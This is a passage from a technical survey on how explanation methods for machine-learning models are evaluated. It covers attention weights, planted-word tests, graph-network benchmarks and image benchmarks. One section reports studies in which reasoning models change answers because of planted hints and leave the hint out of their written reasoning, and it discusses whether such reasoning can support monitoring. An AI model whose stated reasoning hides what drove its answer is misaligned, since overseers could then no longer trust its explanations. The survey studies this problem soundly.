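For example, suppose three words have hidden states that would each push the output towards "business" by 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Their weighted average lies between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights, so the predicted probability lies between 0.87 and 0.89. If the pushes are 0, 0 and 6, the probability can be anything from 0.5 to 0.998, depending on the weights. News articles are probably closer to the first case, since many of their words indicate the topic and each hidden state also carries information from neighbouring words.

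Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights for patients with diabetes altered the predictions considerably, and they suggested that a few decisive words in the notes were responsible. They treated this as an exception, but the uniform-attention results suggest that the Diabetes dataset is one of the better tests of attention, because attention contributes most there.

The decision about which sets to drop was less clear-cut. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST as "borderline" with a gain of 0.009 and excluded 20 Newsgroups with a gain of 0.008. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 messages, so either figure could easily be due to chance. They defended keeping SST by saying that its attention weights changed little when they retrained the model from other starting points. But they could then change SST's weights almost without limit and not make the predictions worse, as would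 be expected of a dataset that doesn't require attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to how Jain and Wallace had found alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each text separately and left the rest of the model unchanged, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. On a scale where 0 means identical weights and about 0.69 is the maximum difference, the new models' weights differed from the originals by 0.41 on Diabetes and IMDB, 0.48 on Anemia and 0.51 on SST, with F1 scores close to those of the original models. Different weights can therefore lead to the same predictions even when the whole model is trained, though the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace had suggested.

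A further test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. On Anemia, the altered weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931), possibly because the two sets were more alike.

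The objection to the news sets limits what Jain and Wallace can conclude about attention in general. It doesn't make an attention heatmap from an AG News classifier any more faithful, because the weights hardly affect the prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) later questioned using attention to get faithful scores for words, when feature attributions exist for that purpose.

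### Planted words

Attribution methods also give conflicting scores for text. Bastings and colleagues show an SST2 sentence in which plain gradients give the word "eastwood" the highest score and LIME gives it the lowest, for the same prediction by the same model. To find out which methods to trust, they planted words that determine the label.

One study enlarged SST2, IMDB and the toxicity set by 20% each by adding modified copies of existing texts. The copies contained invented words, and their labels followed one of three rules. In the simplest, a single invented word determines the label. In the second, that word counts only if another invented word is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two invented words comes first. The study also added some of the invented words to ordinary texts, where they did not affect the label, so that their presence alone would not be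 unusual.

Two checks established that the models used the planted words. Models trained on the mixed data correctly labeled at least 99.7% of new texts with planted words. Models trained only on the original data correctly labeled 50% of these texts, so nothing else in them predicted the label. Few datasets with human annotations could pass the second check.

The score is the share of planted words among an explanation's top-ranked words (the top one for the single-word rule and the top two for the others). With an LSTM, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME all found the single word almost every time in their better configurations. The two-word rules separated them:

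| Dataset | Rule | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Integrated Gradients, unknown-word baseline | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Word in context | 0.76 | 0.72 | **0.87** | 0.84 |
| SST2 | Order of two words | **0.92** | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| IMDB | Word in context | 0.35 | 0.67 | **0.71** | 0.66 |
| IMDB | Order of two words | **0.81** | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
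| Toxicity | Word in context | 0.68 | **0.95** | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity | Order of two words | 0.88 | **0.95** | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The best method changes with both the rule and the dataset. Gradient times input ranks first for the word-order rule in SST2 and last for the word-in-context rule in IMDB. The figures come from one trained model per condition, so the near-tie on word order in IMDB doesn't show which method is better, but many of the other gaps are large.

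On BERT, the size of the plain gradient scored at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, and was always the best method or within 0.01 of the best. On the LSTM, it scored only about 0.5 on the two-word rules. The model being explained can therefore matter more than the dataset.

Small choices within a method also affected its score. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. Averaging the list instead of measuring its overall magnitude lowered the score on single words from 0.99 to about 0.4, because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team had found the planted word in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Replacing the zero baseline in Integrated Gradients with BERT's symbol for a hidden word raised the method's score on single words in IMDB from 0.59 to 0.99.

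The planted words are strings such as "#0" that occur nowhere else in the language. A method that finds them might still miss an ordinary word with several meanings, or a rule that depends on grammar. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the methods that failed than for the methods that succeeded.

### Reasoning that the model writes itself

A large language model can write out steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reasoning models are specially trained to do this at length. The steps are often offered as an explanation, and a common test of them uses multiple-choice questions with a planted hint.

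The model answers a question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint has presumably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. The score is the share of switches in which it does. The hint is a planted reason, like the words in SST2, but it is introduced in the question rather than through training.

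Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The Anthropic study also found the reasoning less faithful on GPQA, the harder set.

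Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, with 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They also varied by hint, from 35.5% when the model was told it had chosen the option before to 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. Young's rates combine the two question sets, so they can't be used to test the finding about harder questions.

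DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure, on questions from the same two sources. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) had found 59% on MMLU alone, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young suggests that R1's score rose from the earlier figure because the hints were more explicit, the model had been updated and a mention was defined more broadly. Without these details, a percentage gives little information about how faithful R1's reasoning is.

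Changing only the definition of faithfulness can change the result substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied different classifiers to the same 10,276 answers. For the professor hint, a search for key phrases followed by a panel of language models counted 97.3% as faithful, while a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted 53.9%. Many of the disputed answers mention the professor, work through the problem and then report arriving at the same option independently. The phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, but Sonnet had instructions to accept only answers that use it as a reason for their choice.

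Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be faithful but incomplete. They tested three small models on three sets of fairly easy questions, and at least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test. Replacing the failed reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

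They also gave the models several attempts and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. But a user normally sees only one attempt, and a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would be enough to produce a figure of about 89% over 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). For hints hidden in formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

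### Do harder questions make reasoning less faithful?

The lower score on GPQA may not reflect worse reasoning. The test counts only answers that change after a hint, and those cases differ between the two sets. On an easy question, the hint has to overcome an answer the model would otherwise give with near certainty, and that conflict is likely to appear in the reasoning. On a hard question, the hint may only have to tip the model slightly between two uncertain options, which is easier to leave out of the reasoning.

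There is also reason to expect the opposite result from a different test. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model in practice. METR recommends treating this reasoning as a scratchpad, a tool for problems that need several steps. A model can do without a scratchpad on easy questions, so its written steps should matter more as questions get harder.

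Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the final answer became wrong. The table gives the share of cases in which the error spread, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks.

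| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on the sets where the model is less accurate. The same happened within MMLU, where Gemma's figure rose from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The MMLU comparison is the cleanest evidence because the question format and the kinds of corruption stay the same.

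Accuracy alone does not determine how often errors spread. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard are about equally accurate, but errors spread in 12.4% of cases for the first and 40.9% for the second. The kind of corruption matters too. On the hard arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number made Gemma's answer wrong in 64.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for a false statement in words. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, even though the kind of corruption made a difference of 46 percentage points within this single task.

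Scoring mistakes probably exaggerate the trend as well. Two people checked a random sample and found that errors had spread in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The datasets stayed in the same order, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K. All three models are small by current standards, and the one with reasoning training often recovered from the corrupted step.

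This result doesn't contradict the Anthropic study. Corrupting a step tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, while adding a hint tests whether the reasoning mentions a known influence. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem and still omit the hint that changed its answer, so measured faithfulness can rise with difficulty on the first test and fall on the second.

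Two other papers also report different results on how faithfulness changes with difficulty. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) sorted 150 clinical questions by how many models answered them correctly. Its score for how far the answer depends on the reasoning rose with difficulty in all six models, in one case from 0.035 on easy questions to 0.382 on hard ones. Only 23 questions were hard, and the paper calls the result exploratory. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that in every dataset and model tested, answers were less faithful when uncertainty about them was greater, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. It counts an answer as less faithful when it depends on steps that shouldn't logically support it, which tests that add a hint or corrupt a step don't measure. Uncertainty is also only a rough stand-in for difficulty.

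MMLU and GPQA are becoming a poor pair for studying how question difficulty affects faithfulness. In Young's tests without hints, the small model OLMo-3-7B answered 79.5% of the MMLU questions and 49.2% of the GPQA questions correctly, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale answered 91.9% and 88.9% correctly. GPQA is only slightly harder than MMLU for the stronger model, so any difference in faithfulness between the two sets could just as well come from their subjects. Sorting questions by how often the tested model gets them right would avoid this problem, and the answers given without hints already provide some of the necessary data.

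## What can planted shapes, molecules, citation networks and trust networks show?

People can't mark the evidence in a network as they do in text, because hardly anyone could say which of 2,000 connections matter for a single node. Ying and colleagues therefore built their own test data when they introduced GNNExplainer in 2019. They attached small shapes, called motifs, to larger graphs and labeled nodes by their place in a shape, so the shape could serve as the correct explanation. Later papers reused both the graphs and the scoring procedure. Critics have since found that a neural network can classify these nodes without using the whole shape, and the reference explanations for molecules have similar problems.

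### Houses, cycles and grids

The best-known of these datasets, BA-Shapes, is a single graph. Ying and colleagues started with a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many connections. They attached 80 "houses" to randomly chosen nodes. Each house is a square with a triangle on top, with five nodes and six edges in total. They also added random edges as noise, one for every ten nodes.

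The finished graph has 700 nodes in four classes: 80 at the top of a house, 160 in the middle, 160 at the bottom and 300 outside the houses. The nodes have no features, so a model can classify them only by their connections. For any node in a house, the reference explanation is the whole house.

Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid use a balanced binary tree, in which every node branches into two, instead of the random graph. The attached shapes are six-node cycles in Tree-Cycles and 3-by-3 grids in Tree-Grid, and the model predicts whether a node belongs to a shape. BA-2Motifs comes from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the PGExplainer method. The dataset consists of many small graphs, and the model classifies each graph as a whole. The sizes below are from *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022).

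| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | What the model predicts | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1 | 700 | A node's place in a house, or outside | The house |
| Tree-Cycles | 1 | 871 | Whether a node is in a cycle | The six-node cycle |
| Tree-Grid | 1 | 1,231 | Whether a node is in a grid | The 3-by-3 grid |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | 25 | Whether a graph contains a house or a cycle | The house or five-node cycle |

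The description of Tree-Cycles doesn't match the data. Ying and colleagues report 80 shapes in each tree dataset. A tree with eight levels below its root has 511 nodes, and adding 80 nine-node grids gives 1,231, as in the table. Adding 80 six-node cycles would give 991, but Tree-Cycles has 871 nodes, which fits 60 cycles. The missing cycles probably make little difference to the scores, but later papers have repeated the figure of 80.

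Ying and colleagues checked whether explanations gave high scores to the edges in the answer key. GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. According to Chaszczewicz, three later methods, PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX, were tested on the same datasets or close variants. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) examined four explanation methods and found that all four of their papers had used BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles.

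### When part of the house is enough

Himmelhuber and colleagues trained a three-layer network on BA-Shapes, then gave it only selected pieces of the graph around a node. For each piece, they recorded whether the network still predicted the right class and the entropy of its output (lower entropy means a more certain prediction).

For left-shoulder nodes, the whole house, the triangle alone and the square alone all nearly always led to the right class, with similarly low entropy. An explanation that highlights only the triangle may therefore be correct and more concise than one that highlights the whole house, but it misses three of the six edges in the answer key.

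Even on average, the house wasn't always the best explanation. For top nodes, the network's predictions were almost as uncertain when it was given the house as when it was given the node alone (entropy of 1.21 against 1.25). For shoulder nodes, entropy was slightly lower when the network was given everything within its reach than when it was given the house (0.93 against 0.96).

The proposed remedy is to try several candidate shapes around each node and use the one that works best for the trained network as the key. This ties the key to the model, but it also favours explanation methods that use the same criterion. GNNExplainer, for example, searches for a subgraph that leaves the network as certain as possible. Choosing the key that way gives GNNExplainer an advantage over methods with a different aim, such as finding the edges whose removal changes the prediction.

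### Good scores for wrong edges

The "accuracy" in the original procedure is ROC AUC. For a node in a house, this is the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the house scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. When there are many edges outside the house, a poor explanation can still have a high ROC AUC.

Suppose there are 600 edges within the network's reach, six of them in the house, and an explanation ranks six wrong edges first and the six house edges next. Each house edge outranks 588 of the 594 other edges, so ROC AUC is 0.99 even though the top six edges are all wrong. Precision–recall AUC, which Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend, depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are correct and would be only about 0.35.

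They calculated both measures for GNNExplainer. The last two columns show how much of the key GNNExplainer found when they kept the top six or top 20 edges.

| Nodes | ROC AUC | Precision–recall AUC | Found with 6 edges | Found with 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 65% | 98% |
| Shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 | 51% | 82% |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 57% | 75% |
| Cycle (Tree-Cycles) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 52% | 97% |

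ROC AUC makes the shoulder nodes look much easier to explain than the cycle nodes, while precision–recall AUC makes them look slightly harder.

The cut-off is also a problem, because Ying and colleagues set the size of each explanation to the size of the correct answer, which nobody would know for a real network. When GNNExplainer highlights 20 edges, it finds nearly all the correct ones for top nodes, but at least 14 of the 20 must be wrong.

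Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, kept this cut-off for two of the older methods they tested. One of these, GNNExplainer, has equal precision and recall on BA-Shapes, at 60.08%, because an explanation with as many edges as the key has one wrong edge for every edge it misses. Their own method, CF², determines the explanation's size itself and scored higher, with 73.15% precision and 68.18% recall.

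Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest searching for the best cut-off on a test set, but this leaks the answer if the cut-off is chosen for its agreement with the answer key.

They also fed the shortened explanations back into the network to see whether it still predicted the same class. On BA-Shapes, the prediction changed for 18% of PGExplainer's explanations, 19% of GNNExplainer's and 39% of those from CF-GNNExplainer, a counterfactual method. It changed for 66% of GNNExplainer's explanations of top nodes. If the prediction changes, the highlighted edges can't be the whole reason for the original prediction.

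The 39% is less damaging than it looks because CF-GNNExplainer searches for the fewest edges whose removal changes the prediction, and those edges may not be enough to produce the prediction on their own. For example, removing one wall may stop a network from recognising a house, but the network wouldn't recognise a house from that wall alone.

The size of the problem is also uncertain. In Tan's experiments on BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer's six-edge explanations preserved the prediction in only 45.62% of cases. The prediction changed in the other 54% or so, nearly three times the rate that Himmelhuber and colleagues found. Both studies used three-layer networks of the same type. The gap may come from how they trained the networks or which nodes they tested, but because of it, neither figure can be taken to describe GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes in general.

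Tan and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing the explanation and checking whether the prediction changed. On Tree-Cycles, all four methods scored 100%, although one removed only 3.44 edges on average. Removing any edge breaks a cycle, so this test can't distinguish a complete explanation from a fragment.

### When the network doesn't need the shape

Faber and colleagues (2021) made a more general criticism in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They prefer planted answers to removal tests on real graphs, which overlook a motif when a second one is enough for the same class (as with repeated praise in a film review) and also produce graphs unlike the training data. But they found that the existing planted datasets could fail too, for reasons that Chaszczewicz groups under four headings:

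- **Default classes.** A network may learn to recognise one motif and assign every other graph to the second class, without using the second motif.
- **Redundant evidence.** Part of a motif may be enough for the right prediction.
- **Trivial explanations.** A method may score well by highlighting whatever is near the node, whether or not the network uses it.
- **Weak or mismatched networks.** A poorly trained network may not have learned the motif, and some designs force a network to use other parts of the graph as well.

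Müller and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that critique, showed the first two problems in practice. They built a graph network, DT+GNN, from small decision trees so a reader can follow every step of its computation.

On BA-2Motifs, DT+GNN reaches 100% test accuracy by learning to recognise only houses. It predicts "house" if at least five nodes look like part of a house, and "cycle" otherwise. In the half of the graphs that contain a cycle, the explanation highlights only one of the cycle's five nodes. The answer key counts this as a failure, but a faithful explanation need not highlight the cycle, because the network never learned to recognise cycles.

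On Tree-Cycles, DT+GNN finds nodes whose neighbours have exactly two connections, which are rare outside the cycles. It uses information from only two steps away, which covers four of the six edges in a six-node cycle, so a faithful explanation can't include the other two. Tree-Grid has a similar shortcut, because the corners of a grid have two connections and the network can work outwards from them. An ordinary graph network may solve these tasks differently, but both kinds reach about 100% accuracy, so accuracy doesn't show how.

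*GraphFramEx* (2022) compared explanation methods for graphs and found that a trivial one, personalised PageRank, did best on planted datasets. PageRank follows a random walk that keeps returning to the node in question and scores other nodes by how often the walk visits them. It uses only the graph, so it would give the same answer for a neural network with random weights, as an edge detector does for images. It does well on these datasets because the correct answer is always a small, tightly connected shape around the node.

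An explanation method can also score well without revealing that a network is biased. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, created MixMotif, a dataset in which they can make the type of base graph predict the label. A network trained on such data may classify a graph by its base and make little use of the motif. PGExplainer's explanations still matched the motif closely, much as they did for a network trained on unbiased data. The true explanation for the biased network is unknown, so the experiment doesn't prove that PGExplainer was wrong in any single case. But if the network did rely on the base, PGExplainer's explanations missed the bias while agreeing with the benchmark's answer key.

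As a remedy, Faber and colleagues propose three new benchmarks, named Infection, Community and Saturation in their code. Müller and colleagues reuse two of them, which they call Infection and Negative Evidence.

Infection is a random graph of 1,000 healthy or infected nodes joined by one-way edges. The model has to predict how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one. If the answer is three, the evidence is a path of three edges, all of which are needed. This task is much less open to shortcuts than one where the model can recognise a cycle from part of it.

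Negative Evidence has ten red nodes, ten blue ones and 1,980 white ones, and the network has to predict whether a white node has more red or more blue neighbours. For a node with five blue neighbours and three red ones, the answer is blue, but the network has to count both colours, so an explanation should include both the blue and the red neighbours. Removing the red neighbours would not change the prediction, so a test that only checks whether the prediction changes would miss their role.

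According to Chaszczewicz, no method did well on all three benchmarks, and PGM-Explainer did badly. These results rule out several earlier excuses for poor performance, but they don't show how the methods would do on real graphs.

### Two sets of molecules called MUTAG

Molecules seem to come with known correct explanations, so researchers don't have to plant them. In the usual task, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the label records whether a compound is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations) in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Chemists know of groups of atoms that can make a compound mutagenic, so an explanation should presumably highlight those groups.

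Ying and colleagues named two such groups, NO₂ (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) and NH₂ (one nitrogen and two hydrogen atoms). Luo and colleagues illustrated PGExplainer with NO₂ as the explanation. According to Tan and colleagues, Luo and colleagues assumed that both groups were the true causes of mutagenicity and removed mutagenic molecules that contained neither.

This key causes trouble partly because researchers have used the name MUTAG for two datasets. The original MUTAG has 188 molecules and comes from a 1991 paper by Debnath and colleagues. The other dataset, Mutagenicity, has 4,337 molecules and dates from 2005. Ying and colleagues used Mutagenicity but called it MUTAG and credited it to the 1991 paper. Müller and colleagues list several other papers that call Mutagenicity by the wrong name.

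The mix-up matters because every molecule in the real MUTAG contains an NO₂ group. The presence of NO₂, supposedly the correct explanation, therefore can't distinguish mutagenic molecules from the others. DT+GNN reached 89% accuracy on MUTAG by predicting that a molecule is mutagenic if it has at least four atoms that each have three neighbours, none of them oxygen. An explanation that highlighted NO₂ would match the usual answer key but be wrong about this network.

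Tan and colleagues also object to NH₂. They cite the 1991 paper, which states that compounds with this group reach their full effect only after enzymes activate them, and that its own data come from tests without activation. They conclude that NH₂ has very little influence in the dataset. But the 1991 paper's statements concern the 188 molecules of MUTAG, and Tan and colleagues apply them to the 4,337 molecules of Mutagenicity, which someone else compiled 14 years later.

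Their better evidence is an earlier finding that NH₂ correlates very weakly with the classification result on the larger dataset. This makes NH₂ a poor ground truth regardless of the chemistry, although a weak overall correlation doesn't rule out an effect that depends on what the group is attached to.

Tan and colleagues replaced the two groups with a single motif, an NO₂ group attached to a benzene ring, which they call the only discriminative motif in the dataset. But by their own counts, this motif explains little of the larger dataset.

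| | With the motif | Without the motif |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 448 | 1,953 |
| Not mutagenic | 83 | 1,853 |

The motif is evidence that a molecule is mutagenic, since 84% of the molecules that contain it are mutagenic, compared with 51% of the rest. But more than four in five mutagenic molecules don't contain it. A rule that called a molecule mutagenic only if it had the motif would be right 53% of the time, less often than calling every molecule mutagenic (55%). An ordinary graph network reached 81% accuracy in Müller's tests, so it must use much more than this motif.

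Tan and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the 2,301 molecules that obey the rule, in effect turning real molecules into a planted dataset. Their network was 98.05% accurate on it, and the motif is a reasonable answer key for its predictions of "mutagenic". But results on the reduced set can't show how well a method would explain a network trained on all 4,337 molecules, because nobody knows the explanation for the 1,953 mutagenic molecules without the motif. The key also has nothing to highlight in a molecule that isn't mutagenic, because the reason for that label is the motif's absence.

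On the reduced set, the four explanation methods were almost equally accurate at sorting edges into those inside and outside the motif, with accuracies from 96.43% to 97.34%, but their F1 scores ranged from 47.39% to 72.56%. The many irrelevant edges inflate accuracy, as they do ROC AUC on BA-Shapes.

### Articles that cite each other

Citation networks don't come with known correct explanations. In Cora and CiteSeer, each node is a research article, each edge is a citation, the features record which words an article uses, and the label is its subject. Tan's version of CiteSeer has 3,312 articles, 4,732 citations, 3,703 features and six subjects.

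Nobody assigned these subjects by a rule about certain words or citations, so the dataset contains no planted reason for an explanation method to recover. *Zorro* (2021), which introduced another such method for graphs, compares collecting the true explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about".

An article's words and citations also provide much of the same information. If an article uses the word "backpropagation", the articles it cites probably do too. As in the copied-column problem, one network might classify an article from its own words and another from its neighbours' words, and the two could agree on nearly every article.

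A graph network may ignore the edges. On PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,113 proteins labeled as enzymes or non-enzymes, DT+GNN counted certain structures and ignored how they were connected. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 70% for an ordinary graph network. Müller and colleagues couldn't easily inspect the Cora citation network in the same way, because it has too many word features for a small decision tree. A simpler check would be to train a classifier on the words alone. If it did as well as the graph network, the dataset would be a poor test of explanations that consist of edges, just as the news articles were a poor test of attention.

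CiteSeer has no key, so Tan and colleagues used the two tests they had also run on the planted shapes: whether an explanation alone preserves the prediction (sufficiency) and whether removing it changes the prediction (necessity). To justify these measures, they compared them with F1 on the three datasets that have a key. On all three, a score combining the two measures ranked the methods in the same order as F1 did. That is encouraging, but they compared only four methods and had designed one of them, CF², to do well on both measures.

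On CiteSeer, CF² selected about three citations per article, and removing them changed the prediction 71% of the time. This network evidently used the citations, even if a different one could predict without them. But an article has fewer than three links on average, so removing three may leave it with none, and that unusual input could itself change the prediction.

High sufficiency is also easy to achieve if an explanation can be large. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, notes that the full input is a faithful explanation. Researchers therefore need to report the size of explanations alongside their scores.

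Tan and colleagues also compared explanations that consist of words. They report a combined score, the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, of 83.60% for CF² and 72.79% for GNNExplainer. The second score appears to be a mistake, because GNNExplainer's sufficiency of 99.50% and necessity of 71.64% have a harmonic mean of 83.3%, which puts it almost level with CF².

### Reddit threads and Bitcoin traders

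Networks of people also lack an answer key for explanations, and it is easy to make up a convincing story about them. Ying and colleagues used 2,000 Reddit discussion threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges. The model has to distinguish question-and-answer threads from general discussions. In the question-and-answer threads, GNNExplainer highlighted two or three users with many connections, which Ying and colleagues found sensible because a few experts typically answer many questions.

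DT+GNN also starts by finding the users with many connections, but it bases its decision on the people around them. It predicts "question and answer" only if at least 25 of those people also interacted with someone else. Both accounts are plausible, and a reader who saw only the first would have no reason to suspect that a network might work the second way.

Bitcoin Alpha and Bitcoin OTC are trading platforms whose members rate how far they trust each other, from −10 to +10. In the trust networks built from these ratings, each node is a trader and each edge is a rating. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe in their privacy survey, the features summarise ratings and the label is whether the trader is trustworthy.

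A faithful explanation can score badly against an answer key based on the ratings. The obvious key for an untrustworthy trader is the set of members who gave low ratings. Their ratings are a reasonable account of why people distrust the trader, but a network may not need information from those members to make its prediction. Suppose five members have each given a trader −10, and the trader's features include the average rating received. The network can make its prediction from that average without using any neighbour. A faithful explanation would then attribute the prediction entirely to the average and score zero against the key.

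Such a key tests faithfulness only if a researcher removes the summaries from the features, or at least shows that the network's predictions depend on the individual ratings. Otherwise, the key measures plausibility, as the human annotations of reviews do.

### What newer benchmarks changed

In 2019, Ying and colleagues argued that gradient methods were unsuitable for graphs, partly because a connection is either present or absent and can't change by a small amount. Their results on planted shapes supported this view, but later comparisons on other data often favoured gradients. *GraphFramEx* added ten real datasets without answer keys, and plain gradients did best overall on them. It also includes a guide to choosing a method based on what the user wants from an explanation. When its makers tried the guide on a new dataset, the best method was one the guide didn't recommend for any purpose.

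Chaszczewicz describes two suites designed to avoid the problems Faber and colleagues had identified. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues published a generator of artificial graphs in 2023, along with three real datasets they had modified so that each graph has only one correct explanation. SubgraphX did best on the artificial graphs, while gradient methods did best on the real ones. Longa and colleagues built more planted datasets in 2022 and found that the best method varied by dataset. Some methods also worked well for certain neural network designs and failed for others.

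These suites improve the answer keys, but a researcher still has to check whether a particular network uses the planted reason. *GInX-Eval* (2023) offers a way to do this. It uses six datasets, five of them with an answer key, including BA-2Motifs and MUTAG. It tests the answer key as if it were an explanation, alongside seven explanation methods, and compares it with random scores and with an inverted key that gives the highest scores to the wrong edges. If, on a faithfulness measure, the true key does no better than random scores, either the network doesn't use the planted reason or the measure can't detect that it does. In both cases, a low score for an explanation method isn't evidence against the method.

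## Do datasets with built-in answers settle which method is right?

A planted reason is a fair test of an explanation only if the model relies on it, as the graph motifs showed. Researchers working with images and tables have tried more ways to check that it does.

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image benchmarks with built-in answers and sorts them by where the answer comes from. In 12, the model has to recognise a particular element of the image, and a good explanation should highlight that element. In three, the makers assign importance to several elements in advance, for example by letting one push the output up and another push it down. Only one, FunnyBirds, takes its answer from experiments on the trained model. The answers in the other 15 come from the design of the images, so each benchmark needs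 an argument that the model works as the design intended.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by cutting objects out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. It has ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. Each image has two labels, such as "dog" and "bamboo forest", so the same images can train one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

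Every object appears equally often in every scene, so a dog, for example, doesn't help a network recognise a forest. The network might still respond to the dog, so Yang and Kim checked this by removing either the object or the scene. Guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
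| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

This evidence concerns two particular networks, so anyone who trains new ones has to repeat the check. It supports only the claim that the dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network. It doesn't show which part of the dog the object network uses.

BAM's main score stays within that limit. It is the average attribution to the object's pixels for the object network, minus the average for the scene network. Among the feature attribution methods, Grad-CAM had the largest difference, while guided backpropagation gave the object similar attributions for both networks. Plain gradients did poorly on this score but well on a second one, which tests whether the scene network's explanation assigns less attribution to the dog than to the patch of scenery it covers.

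Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks on data in which dogs appeared in every image of one scene class, two classes, and so on up to ten. They expected the dog to matter less for recognising bamboo forests as dogs became more common in other scenes. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six classes, and by almost nothing when they appeared in seven or more. The dog's importance did fall as expected, but suddenly instead of steadily, so an answer key based only on how common the dogs were would have ranked several networks that hardly differ.

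One of the BAM tests has a weaker basis. Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it to a scene left the network's outputs almost unchanged, then counted any explanation that highlighted the patch as mistaken. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients highlighted it in over 80% of images. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignores the patch, because the patch may hide some evidence for "forest" and supply an equal amount of its own.

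### When accuracy is the only evidence

Many benchmarks rely only on the argument that an accurate model must be using the planted feature.

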